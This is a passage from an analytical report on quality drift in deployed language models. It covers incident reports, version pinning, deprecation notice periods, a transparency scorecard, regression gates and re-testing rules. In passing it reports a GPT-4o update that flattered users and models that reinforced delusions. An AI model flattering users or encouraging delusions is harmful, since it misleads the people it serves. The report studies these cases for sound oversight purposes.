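Anthropic twice changed its account of which models a token-selection fault had affected. On 9 September, it announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two issues, including this fault, which had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September it added Opus 3. In its full report on 17 September, it confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5 and said that it had been unable to reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The log gives 26 August as the start date, while the report gives both 25 and 26 August.

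An operator who re-tested on 1 September might have measured a temporarily broken service. If that result had replaced the January figure, the operator's newest estimate would have been the least accurate one two weeks later. The repairs also did not restore the old system exactly. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and warned that a few customers might need to readjust a setting that controls which unlikely tokens the software discards. The operator would have had to run the test once more to find out whether the January estimate held again.

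### Changes in the product around the model

The third report, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, also concerns Claude Code. Claude Code sends a programmer's requests to a Claude model through the API, together with its own system prompt, a setting for how much the model should reason, and the earlier part of the session. The report describes three changes to what Claude Code sends with the requests. The changes also affected two related products, but Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

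On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less delay. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but most users kept the new default. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

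Here the tests had detected the loss, and the disagreement was about how much it mattered. Losses on the hardest tasks may also have been larger than the average over most tasks showed. In the shop example's terms, the failure rates $f_i$ need not rise equally, and a programmer who mostly sends difficult requests has a different $F$ from the average user.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code sessions cheaper and quicker to resume after they had been idle for more than an hour. When a user returned to such a session, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it instead deleted older reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, it repeated itself and used tools oddly.

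This change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without finding the bug. A test that begins a fresh session for each task would never reach the faulty state. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

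On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure their effect. In one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

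Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop. If it means three percentage points on a test with a success rate of 80% (an invented figure), a tester comparing two independent sets of runs would need about 2,900 runs in each to detect it reliably. One of many evaluations may also show a drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. A small test set could easily have missed the effect of a single line in the system prompt.

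### Why the complaints were hard to interpret

Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to staff using different builds of the program from customers. The changes also overlapped and affected different users at different times. On 14 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted a Microsoft research manager who had found the tool sloppy and forgetful of instructions over the previous two weeks, even at the maximum effort setting. The bug that discarded reasoning was active for most of that time, and a higher effort setting would not have fixed it.

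The most detailed outside evidence came from one team's logs. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the number of files the model read per file edited fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March. Reading less before editing is a plausible sign of shallower work, and it can be measured without judging whether each answer was correct. The decline began by mid-February, before the first change on Anthropic's list.

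The team also went from running 1–3 sessions at a time in February to 5–10 or more in early March, across more projects. Its API requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March, so some of the decline may come from a different mix of tasks. The early period has much less data, with roughly 1,200 edits compared with about 15,000 in mid-March. Claude itself wrote the analysis. The weekly figures fell most steeply between the last week of January and the first week of February, before any of the changes that either side blamed.

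Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of the analysis in a Hacker News reply posted as bcherny. The team had linked the decline to an update that removed the model's reasoning from the saved logs. Cherny said the update hid the reasoning without shortening it, but he named two other changes that could have reduced it. One was the lower default effort, and the other, from 9 February, let the new Opus 4.6 model decide how long to think. He said Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. The report of 23 April covers only the first, so it leaves the February part of the decline unexplained. It may omit the February change because that change did no harm, or because nobody had established whether it did.

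Other figures from that spring are even harder to use. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of a security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure is far lower, but it covers only the effect of the brevity instruction on one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests compare two models, so they can't show how the March changes affected either one.

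Suppose a software company had tested Opus 4.6 through the API in February and given its programmers Claude Code. If Anthropic is right that the API was unaffected, repeating the test in late March would have shown the same failure rate even as the programmers' results got worse. One commenter quoted by InfoQ made a similar objection to Anthropic's published benchmarks, saying they no longer described the product once the system prompt changed. Another user reported that the brevity wording was still in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. The report's dates come from Anthropic, and customers may see a change end on a different day.

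### Losses that a developer publishes in advance

Anthropic had measured the trade-off of the lower effort setting before release. OpenAI also accepted a trade-off, and published the results at once. It put GPT-6 Luna into the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and on 29 October it updated the model to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures.

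| OpenAI test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's score on the last test. If the old score was equally uncertain, the fall is a little more than two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An estimate for the free product from 7 October stayed valid for 22 days. The factual error rates appear only in a chart without figures, so a customer can tell that the old estimate is too low but not by how much. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the model it had replaced at the start of the month, so someone who last tested in August would have seen an improvement.

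Even a dated announcement may not apply to every product that uses the model's name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, Codex kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month of release. A failure rate reported for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that August was meaningful only if it came with both the month and the product.

### How long the changes lasted

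The table compares the seven changes from the three reports. Durations run from the first release to the fix or reversal. Later dates for some platforms are in brackets.

| Change | Part of the system | Time in effect | How the developer found it | Why earlier checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Weights | About 5 days | Complaints and early usage data, within 2 days of full release | No test for sycophancy |
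| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, 2025 | Routing | 30 days (up to 44 on Amazon's service) | Complaints from early August, investigation from late August | Small share of requests, no continuous tests on live servers |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Server settings | 8 days for Sonnet 4, under 3 for Opus 4.1 | Investigation after complaints | No check for stray characters |
| Token selection, 2025 | Serving software | 9 or 10 days for Haiku 3.5, up to 18 for Opus 3 | Investigation, then complaints about Opus 3 | Appeared only under certain conditions |
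| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Default setting | 34 days | Complaints soon after release | Tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Discarded reasoning, 2026 | Session history | 15 days | Complaints, then more than a week to confirm the cause | Needed a session left idle for an hour |
| Brevity instruction, 2026 | System prompt | 4 days | Broader evaluation during an investigation | Too few kinds of evaluation |

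The longest-lasting change was the one that Anthropic had made on purpose and told users about. How long a change lasts depends on how quickly the developer accepts that something is wrong and how hard the cause is to find. OpenAI needed a weekend because anyone could see its model's flattery in ordinary conversation. Anthropic needed weeks to tell complaints caused by a small share of misrouted requests from the usual ones.

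A customer's own repeat tests would have caught these changes only by luck. Someone who tested every affected product on the first day of each month would have tested during five of the seven periods, including all three of the 2025 serving faults on 1 September. Someone who tested on the 15th would have hit only two, the early phase of the misrouting and the lower effort setting, and would have missed the brevity instruction by a day. Even a test during the right period could have caught the problem only if it included the kind of request or session that went wrong.

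Complaints reached the developers before their own tests pointed to a cause, so user reports are a good reason to re-test early. Unlike a benchmark, they cover the full range of real use, including sessions that people leave overnight. But they don't include the total number of uses, so they can't give a failure rate, and the number of reports depends on news coverage and users' expectations as well as on failures.

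### What published cases leave out

Nobody can calculate from these reports how often updates go wrong. Let $N$ be the number of changes that developers make in a year, $h$ the share that do harm, $s$ the share of harmful changes that someone notices and $r$ the share of those that the developer explains in public. The number of published cases is

$$K = N\,h\,s\,r .$$

Only $K$ is visible. If, for illustration, users noticed half of all harmful changes and developers explained a quarter of those, seven published cases would mean 56 harmful changes. With other equally plausible shares, the total could be ten or several hundred. The number of harmless changes is also unknown, so the cases can't support a statement such as "one update in twenty fails". Anthropic says in its 2025 report that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail.

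The cases that reach the public are probably unusual in being easy to notice. Anyone reading the output can see flattery, Thai words in an English answer or a programming assistant's forgetfulness. If the same faults had instead raised the share of slightly wrong drug doses from 1% to 2%, few individual users would have seen a pattern. One user quoted by InfoQ says that in automated work, a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later. According to the same article, Claude Code sometimes passes work to the cheaper Haiku model, and users can see this only in detailed logs.

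The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is a partial example of a problem that escaped notice. According to Altman, it was already too flattering, yet OpenAI kept it in use for about a month and then restored it as the fix for the April version. If the April update had not been even more flattering, OpenAI might not have discussed the March version's flattery publicly.

Outsiders also have to take the developers' word for the causes. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power, which the company denies. benvanik's hourly figures don't settle the question, because the estimated amount of reasoning after early March was lower in off-peak hours than in working hours, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple shortage. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with the lower default effort only if "model" means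 the weights and not the settings. Such a promise doesn't guarantee that last month's failure rate still holds.

The reports contain very few measurements of the harm. The 0.8% and 16% are shares of requests that went to the wrong servers, and Anthropic does not say how many of those requests got a worse answer. For the lower effort setting, it says only that results were slightly worse. The 3% drop is the only measured change in performance for any of the seven cases, and it comes from a single evaluation, so none of them shows how far off a customer's own estimate would have been.

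## Provider documents: what version pinning guarantees

Version pinning would have prevented few of these incidents. Six of the seven changes did not alter the weights, and the seventh, which made GPT-4o flatter users, occurred in ChatGPT, where OpenAI chooses the version. API customers can pin a model, but their protection depends on the provider's naming and retirement policies.

### How pinning works in practice

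Every API request names a model, and software can pin a version by requesting `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, for example, instead of `gpt-5`. Anthropic releases each updated version under a new model ID, but its aliases for older models move to newer snapshots. According to an earlier version of its documentation, this typically happens within a week of a snapshot's release, so an estimate made through an alias can go out of date within days.

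Replies often include a field naming the model that answered. If the shop saves this field with every answer, it can see when the name it requests starts to return a different model. But the field contains only what the provider reports, and it doesn't show changes in the system around the model. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour from a stable model ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

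### Notice periods and lifetimes

A pinned snapshot lasts only until its provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its chat aliases. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates, and Google promises advance notice of the exact date but gives no minimum period.

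The table shows how long some recent models lasted, or will last if the providers keep to their announced dates. The release dates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come from the models' names.

| Model name | Released | Retirement announced | End of service | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
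| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| `gemini-2.0-flash-001` | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4.1 and its remaining GPT-4o snapshots. Its page gives no reason. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that this shutdown comes "without required notice", and the policy's wording supports the complaint unless OpenAI had an unstated safety or compliance reason.

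Anthropic has kept its promise, but its notice periods have become shorter. In 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months, while its five announcements since December 2025 each gave 60 to 62 days. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 5 August 2026 for Opus 4.1 and 29 September 2026 for Sonnet 4.5, each a year after the model's release. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on that date and scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for two months after its earliest date. A customer who adopts a new Claude model on its release day can therefore plan on about a year of use, but one who adopts it nine months later may have to move again within three months.

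Retiring a model also prevents outsiders from checking old results. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one to shut down on 23 October 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without both snapshots. In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew `gpt-5-chat-latest`, the alias that Kirgis and colleagues tested. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

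### When a dated name returns a newer model

Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and a retired model ID on Google Cloud typically returns an error. On its separate Gemini API, however, Google has kept some retired names working by redirecting their requests to a newer model.

The best-known case is from May 2025, when Google redirected `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to the `05-06` version. In the opening post of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, a developer described the change as silent, with no prior announcement. Another developer posted an API response whose model version field named the May model, although his software had requested the March one. Anyone who had saved that field could have dated the change exactly.

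One developer in the thread said that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. The opening poster said that the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found an error in their cost figures for the March model but could no longer correct it, because requests for it now went to the May model. Others replied that Google had always said preview models could change without notice. The opening poster accepted this but argued that a date in a name implies a fixed model, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic.

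Google's list of deprecations still gives 2 December 2025 as the shutdown date for the March name, so a reader would conclude that the model lasted more than eight months. Counting from the date in its name, it lasted six weeks. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, the May name was also redirected, to the general release, `gemini-2.5-pro`.

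Google now redirects requests for generally available models as well as previews. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated the generally available `gemini-3.7-flash` and announced that requests for it now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`. It did the same with `gemini-3.5-flash`, released in May, sending those requests to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Google's changelog has no earlier notice of either change, although the company may have emailed customers. A failure rate that a customer measured for `gemini-3.7-flash` on its release day no longer described the model behind that name 56 days later. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has also told users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, with about four weeks' notice, that it will route their requests to newer models from 1 December 2026.

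Redirecting requests instead of returning an error keeps the assistant working for a shop that missed the announcement, but gives the shop no sign that its January estimate has expired. One developer in the 2025 thread said he would rather see the endpoint go offline, so that he found out at once instead of debugging for hours. An error is safer for anyone who relies on a measured failure rate, but a customer can get much the same protection by having the software raise an alarm whenever the returned model name differs from the requested one.

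How long a model version stays available can depend on the platform as well as the model name. In May 2025 one user reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* that the March model was still available through Vertex, Google's cloud service for businesses. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another customer found that the documentation for one Google platform gave a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model, while the documentation for the other gave no shutdown date.

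### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall checked how well such policies let an outsider follow a model over time. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven inference hosts. It has 29 questions on topics such as versioning, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, plus four that apply only to hosts.

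One author answered all the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and saved a quotation and link for each score. The other author audited whether the evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the questions, so the rate of agreement between two raters is unknown. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

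| What the rater looked for | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Published safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A changelog that covers changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
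| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for an outsider to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

The paper's text says four of nine changelogs cover behaviour, but the code beside it gives three of nine. The accompanying spreadsheet probably has the correct count. With either count, at least five of the nine developers report new models and prices more consistently than changes to models people already use.

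OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. Outsiders had limited access to Meta's API during the study, which may partly explain its low score. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score means a lack of public evidence and does not imply misconduct. Many of the documents they cite date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores do not reflect Google's redirections in October 2026.

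Published test results can't always be matched to the model customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports safety tests, gives detailed results for models named `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`. API customers request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to making this match possible, because it states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some with the safeguards removed.

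Seven of the nine providers also run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Chatbot users therefore cannot tell whether an estimate for a pinned API model applies to what they are using.

Companies can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed its copy until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired a March 2024 version of its Command R model in September 2025, while Bedrock continued to offer it until August 2026. A customer can therefore keep using a model through a host after its developer retires it, but a reliability estimate remains valid there only if the customer tested that host's endpoint, since its filters and serving software may differ. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API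 doesn't have.

Replicate, an inference host, offers the strongest form of pinning in the study. It identifies each deployed model by a *content hash*, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing a file changes the code, so an evaluator who records the code can later check whether the deployed files are identical. Replicate also keeps old versions available. It scored three out of four, the same as five of the other six hosts, partly because the relevant question gives the same credit for any permanent identifier.

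The hashes show that a provider can link an evaluation to a fixed set of files. Replicate's customers still have to trust that the machines run the files behind the published code. Batches and hardware, which a hash doesn't control, can also change an answer even when the weights are identical. Developers with secret weights could publish hashes without revealing the weights, but outsiders couldn't recompute the hashes without the files.

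Outside testing also faces legal limits. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products, and Cohere bars access for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Such clauses seem unlikely to worry a shop that checks its own assistant, but an independent laboratory that wants to publish a comparison faces more legal risk. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest, along with conditions under which providers would have to test again.

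### What pinning does for each kind of drift

In the limit derived earlier, $F_t \le F_0 + d + A + V$, pinning affects only $V$, the share of requests on which the system now gives a different outcome. If the provider keeps its promise, pinning prevents changes to the weights, which are likely the largest source of such differences. Routers, classifiers and serving software can still change. All three of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 affected models whose weights had not changed, so a pinned model ID would have given no protection. The monitoring evidence is also mixed. Chauvin and colleagues saw no large changes on OpenAI's endpoints but many on hosts that serve models with fixed, public weights.

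Pinning does nothing about $A$, the share of right answers that have changed, or about $d$, the shift in the mix of requests. The shop's invented figures show how much remains. With all three kinds of drift in the same year, its failure rate rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. If the shop had pinned the January snapshot, the provider's switch in October would not have doubled the failures on disputed charges, and the December rate would have been

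$$50\%\times 1\% + 20\%\times 51\% + 30\%\times 10\% = 13.7\% .$$

Correcting the return period in the system prompt as well would have brought the rate down to 3.9%. In this example, editing one sentence of the prompt helps far more than pinning does. Pinning could easily help more for a product whose facts rarely change and whose output goes straight into other software, because it prevents failures like GPT-4's change in formatting in 2023.

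Pinning a model may make the other two kinds of drift harder to notice. The model name in the logs stays the same, old answers come back word for word, and re-running the January test with its original answer key gives the same score. These are signs that the model is stable, but a manager could mistake them for signs that the assistant is still reliable.

### Staying on an old version

Customers have good reasons to keep a snapshot that works, since they have written their prompts around its behaviour and measured its failure rate on their own requests. A newer model may be better on average but worse on the requests that matter to them, a pattern that researchers call *negative flips*. Pinning also lets customers test a newer model and choose when to switch. In one forum thread, a user asks OpenAI not to retire GPT-4.1 until it offers "a genuine behavioral replacement", which suggests that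 some customers value consistent behaviour more than higher benchmark scores.

The most predictable drawback of staying on an old model version is stale knowledge. Customers also miss safety improvements. Anyone who could have pinned the August 2025 model behind `gpt-5-chat-latest` would have kept a version that encouraged delusions far more than the October one did. When OpenAI announced that it would end API access to `chatgpt-4o-latest`, many users campaigned to save GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, disagreed with them, arguing that training had made GPT-4o especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign was evidence of the problem.

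In early 2026, Anthropic warned on its retirements page that deprecated models "are likely to be less reliable than active models". The warning was gone by October, and Anthropic published no figures, so it's unclear how large the effect was or whether it still exists.

Customers on old model versions can benefit when a provider changes the system around the model. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, for example, missed many more attempts when nobody retrained it. If pinning also froze the safety classifiers, customers would be left with an increasingly outdated filter. Updating the filters while keeping the weights fixed protects against new attacks, but the new filters occasionally refuse requests that were allowed in the customer's original test.

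Waiting also makes the eventual move harder. Anthropic recommends replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5, but Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if the customer sets the temperature to anything but its default. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. A customer who ran the original test at a temperature of zero can't repeat it under the same conditions on the new model, and some software will stop working until someone removes the setting.

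Keeping an old version makes the most sense in a narrow workflow with a fixed output format, where the customer supplies all the facts that change. It makes the least sense for an open-ended assistant that talks to the public about their health or personal lives, because new kinds of request keep arriving and safety fixes matter most there. In both cases the provider will eventually retire the snapshot, so pinning is more useful for choosing when to change versions than for avoiding a change.

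### Tests before adopting a new version

In ordinary software, a company can write tests against the documented behaviour of a component it depends on. Providers publish no such specification for a language model, and Chishti and colleagues conclude that the company deploying the model has to write its own. Their proposal has three parts. *Production contracts* are measurable rules for what the model must do in a given product. A *risk-category-based regression suite* groups test requests by what could go wrong and scores each group separately. *Compatibility gates* compare those scores with the contract and hold back a new version for review if any group falls short.

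Their example is an assistant that writes code for business software. Code that works with a database has to pass more than 95% of its tests, including all the mandatory ones. All structured data has to follow the required format, and no code may fail a security test. Testers run each item several times, save the model name and time with every result, and compare each group of results with its threshold. If a group fails, they can change the prompt, revise the workflow or fall back on another model, and then test again.

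The shop could group its requests into order tracking, return rules, disputed charges, and refund instructions that go directly into its payment software. Scoring these groups separately would have exposed the October switch. The overall failure rate rose by only one percentage point, which takes thousands of requests to detect, but the failure rate on disputed charges rose from 10% to 20%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 200 disputes on each version are enough to detect that change.

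Chishti and colleagues' own trial used only 25 prompts but found the kinds of failure that a gate should catch. Some models returned empty data because of security concerns, one wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of labels. A person reading the answers might not mind, but a program expecting the old layout would fail. The trial was too small to show how often new versions have such problems.

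Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition. Chance makes such thresholds less strict than they look. If the gate requires a pass rate above 95% on a group of 100 test requests, a model whose true pass rate is 97% will fail about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is only 92% will pass about 9% of the time. A rule of "no security failures" is weaker still in a small test, because a model that passes all 30 security requests could still have a true failure rate as high as 9.5%. Adding groups also increases false alarms. With ten groups, each with a 5% chance of failing a perfectly good model, the gate will block that model about 40% of the time.

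Running the old and new snapshots on the same requests in the same week avoids some of these problems by replacing an arbitrary threshold with a direct comparison. OpenAI recommends doing this before moving traffic. Both versions have to be available at once, which for a Claude model may last only 60 days after the retirement notice, though customers who start when the new version comes out usually have much longer. When a provider moves an alias or redirects a pinned name, there is no overlap, and the gate can detect the change only after it has reached the customer's users.

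The recommended replacement may also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI told users of `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who had tested the first recommendation had no results for the new one. OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, which customers use to run such tests. They have been unable to edit their tests since 31 October, and the platform shuts down on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5 does.

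## Rules and calculations for how often to re-test

Compatibility gates apply when a customer is about to adopt a new version. Between versions, the customer still has to decide when to repeat the test. They can repeat it at fixed intervals (*calendar-based* re-testing) or after an event that could have made the estimate wrong (*trigger-based* re-testing).

Scheduled tests don't depend on anyone noticing a change, but they are slow to respond to one. If a change is equally likely at any moment, it goes untested for half the interval between tests on average, which is two weeks with monthly tests and six months with yearly ones. A test triggered by an event can start within hours, but only if someone thought to watch for that event. The shop could have tested its assistant on the day it cut the return period, because its own staff made that decision. It had no warning when its provider switched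 models in October, unless its software compared the model name in each reply with an earlier one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, which its drafters expected to apply to five to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

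The rules on re-assessment are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must write a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to the most capable models) acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

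| What the company must do | When |
|---|---|
| Assess all systemic risks in full | Before release, with each six-monthly update, and whenever something materially undermines the Model Report's reasoning |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models, or sooner if something undermines the reasoning |
| Review its own safety framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
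| Run lighter tests, such as automated ones | At points the company chooses, based for example on time, computing power or user access |

A company doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so the up-to-date report required by the six-month deadline may rest partly on old tests. The deadline doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. A snapshot that the company doesn't change can therefore go more than six months without a new report, even if people now use it for different tasks.

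The event-based triggers fill much of this gap. They include a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, a serious incident involving this model or a similar one, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests (whether their results hold outside the test). The Code therefore covers more than changes to the model. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions only new releases and significant updates as examples, which could make the rule seem narrower than it is.

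Under the Code, if a company deliberately makes a change that undermines the report's reasoning, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For other events, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of them. The company also decides what counts as material, so a slow change in requests might never prompt an update.

When companies judge a risk acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment and for people finding ways around its safeguards. This resembles adding an allowance for drift to a measured failure rate, although the Code gives no formula for the margin's size.

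The shop has none of these duties. They concern the provider's model and its most serious risks, so a provider could comply fully without learning how often its customers' assistants give wrong answers about refunds.

### Company frameworks and medical devices

Anthropic has changed its schedule several times. An earlier version of its safety policy set a three-month interval for evaluations. In an October 2024 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and argues that the extra time improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A tight schedule can therefore make each estimate worse, because testers have less time to bring out what a model can do.

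Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't set a maximum age for those results.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also produce one when it finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and it then has 30 days to publish. A change in how people use an existing model doesn't trigger an analysis, so the company would cover it in the next scheduled report. Existing models may get little space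 there. According to its contents list, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about one page of its long chapter on misaligned AI to models other than the two it focuses on.

The same report shows what a periodic review can find. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, writes that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Neither trigger would have prompted a review, because missing filters don't make a model more capable. But the February review missed the gap, which must have begun by September 2025, since it lasted 11 months and ended by mid-August.

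The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses a trigger, requiring a new assessment when a model's deployment conditions change so much that earlier reports no longer apply, for example when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it. This covers changes in use that OpenAI makes possible, but not a gradual shift in what people ask. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run evaluations for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so its schedule followed the development of models more than their use.

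The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different system for medical devices that contain AI. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the software changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Because the manufacturer commits to a test before it has the new version, it can't choose an easier one after seeing the results. The plan covers only changes to the device, so it sets no date for re-testing software that stays the same while patients or medical practice change.

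| Rule | Fixed interval | Changed model | Changed use | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Yes, if it undermines earlier tests |
| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months | At once if it is significantly more capable | In the next report at the earliest | In the next report at the earliest |
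| FDA change control plan | None | Yes, for the changes in the plan | No | No |

### How long an endpoint goes without a detected change

Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy derives its interval from a measured rate of change. Field data give a rough way to do so. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of hourly monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and independently of each other, the chance that an endpoint goes for a time $t$ without one is

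$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has a 65% chance of no detected change after six months and a 42% chance after a year. Half of all endpoints would change within about ten months.

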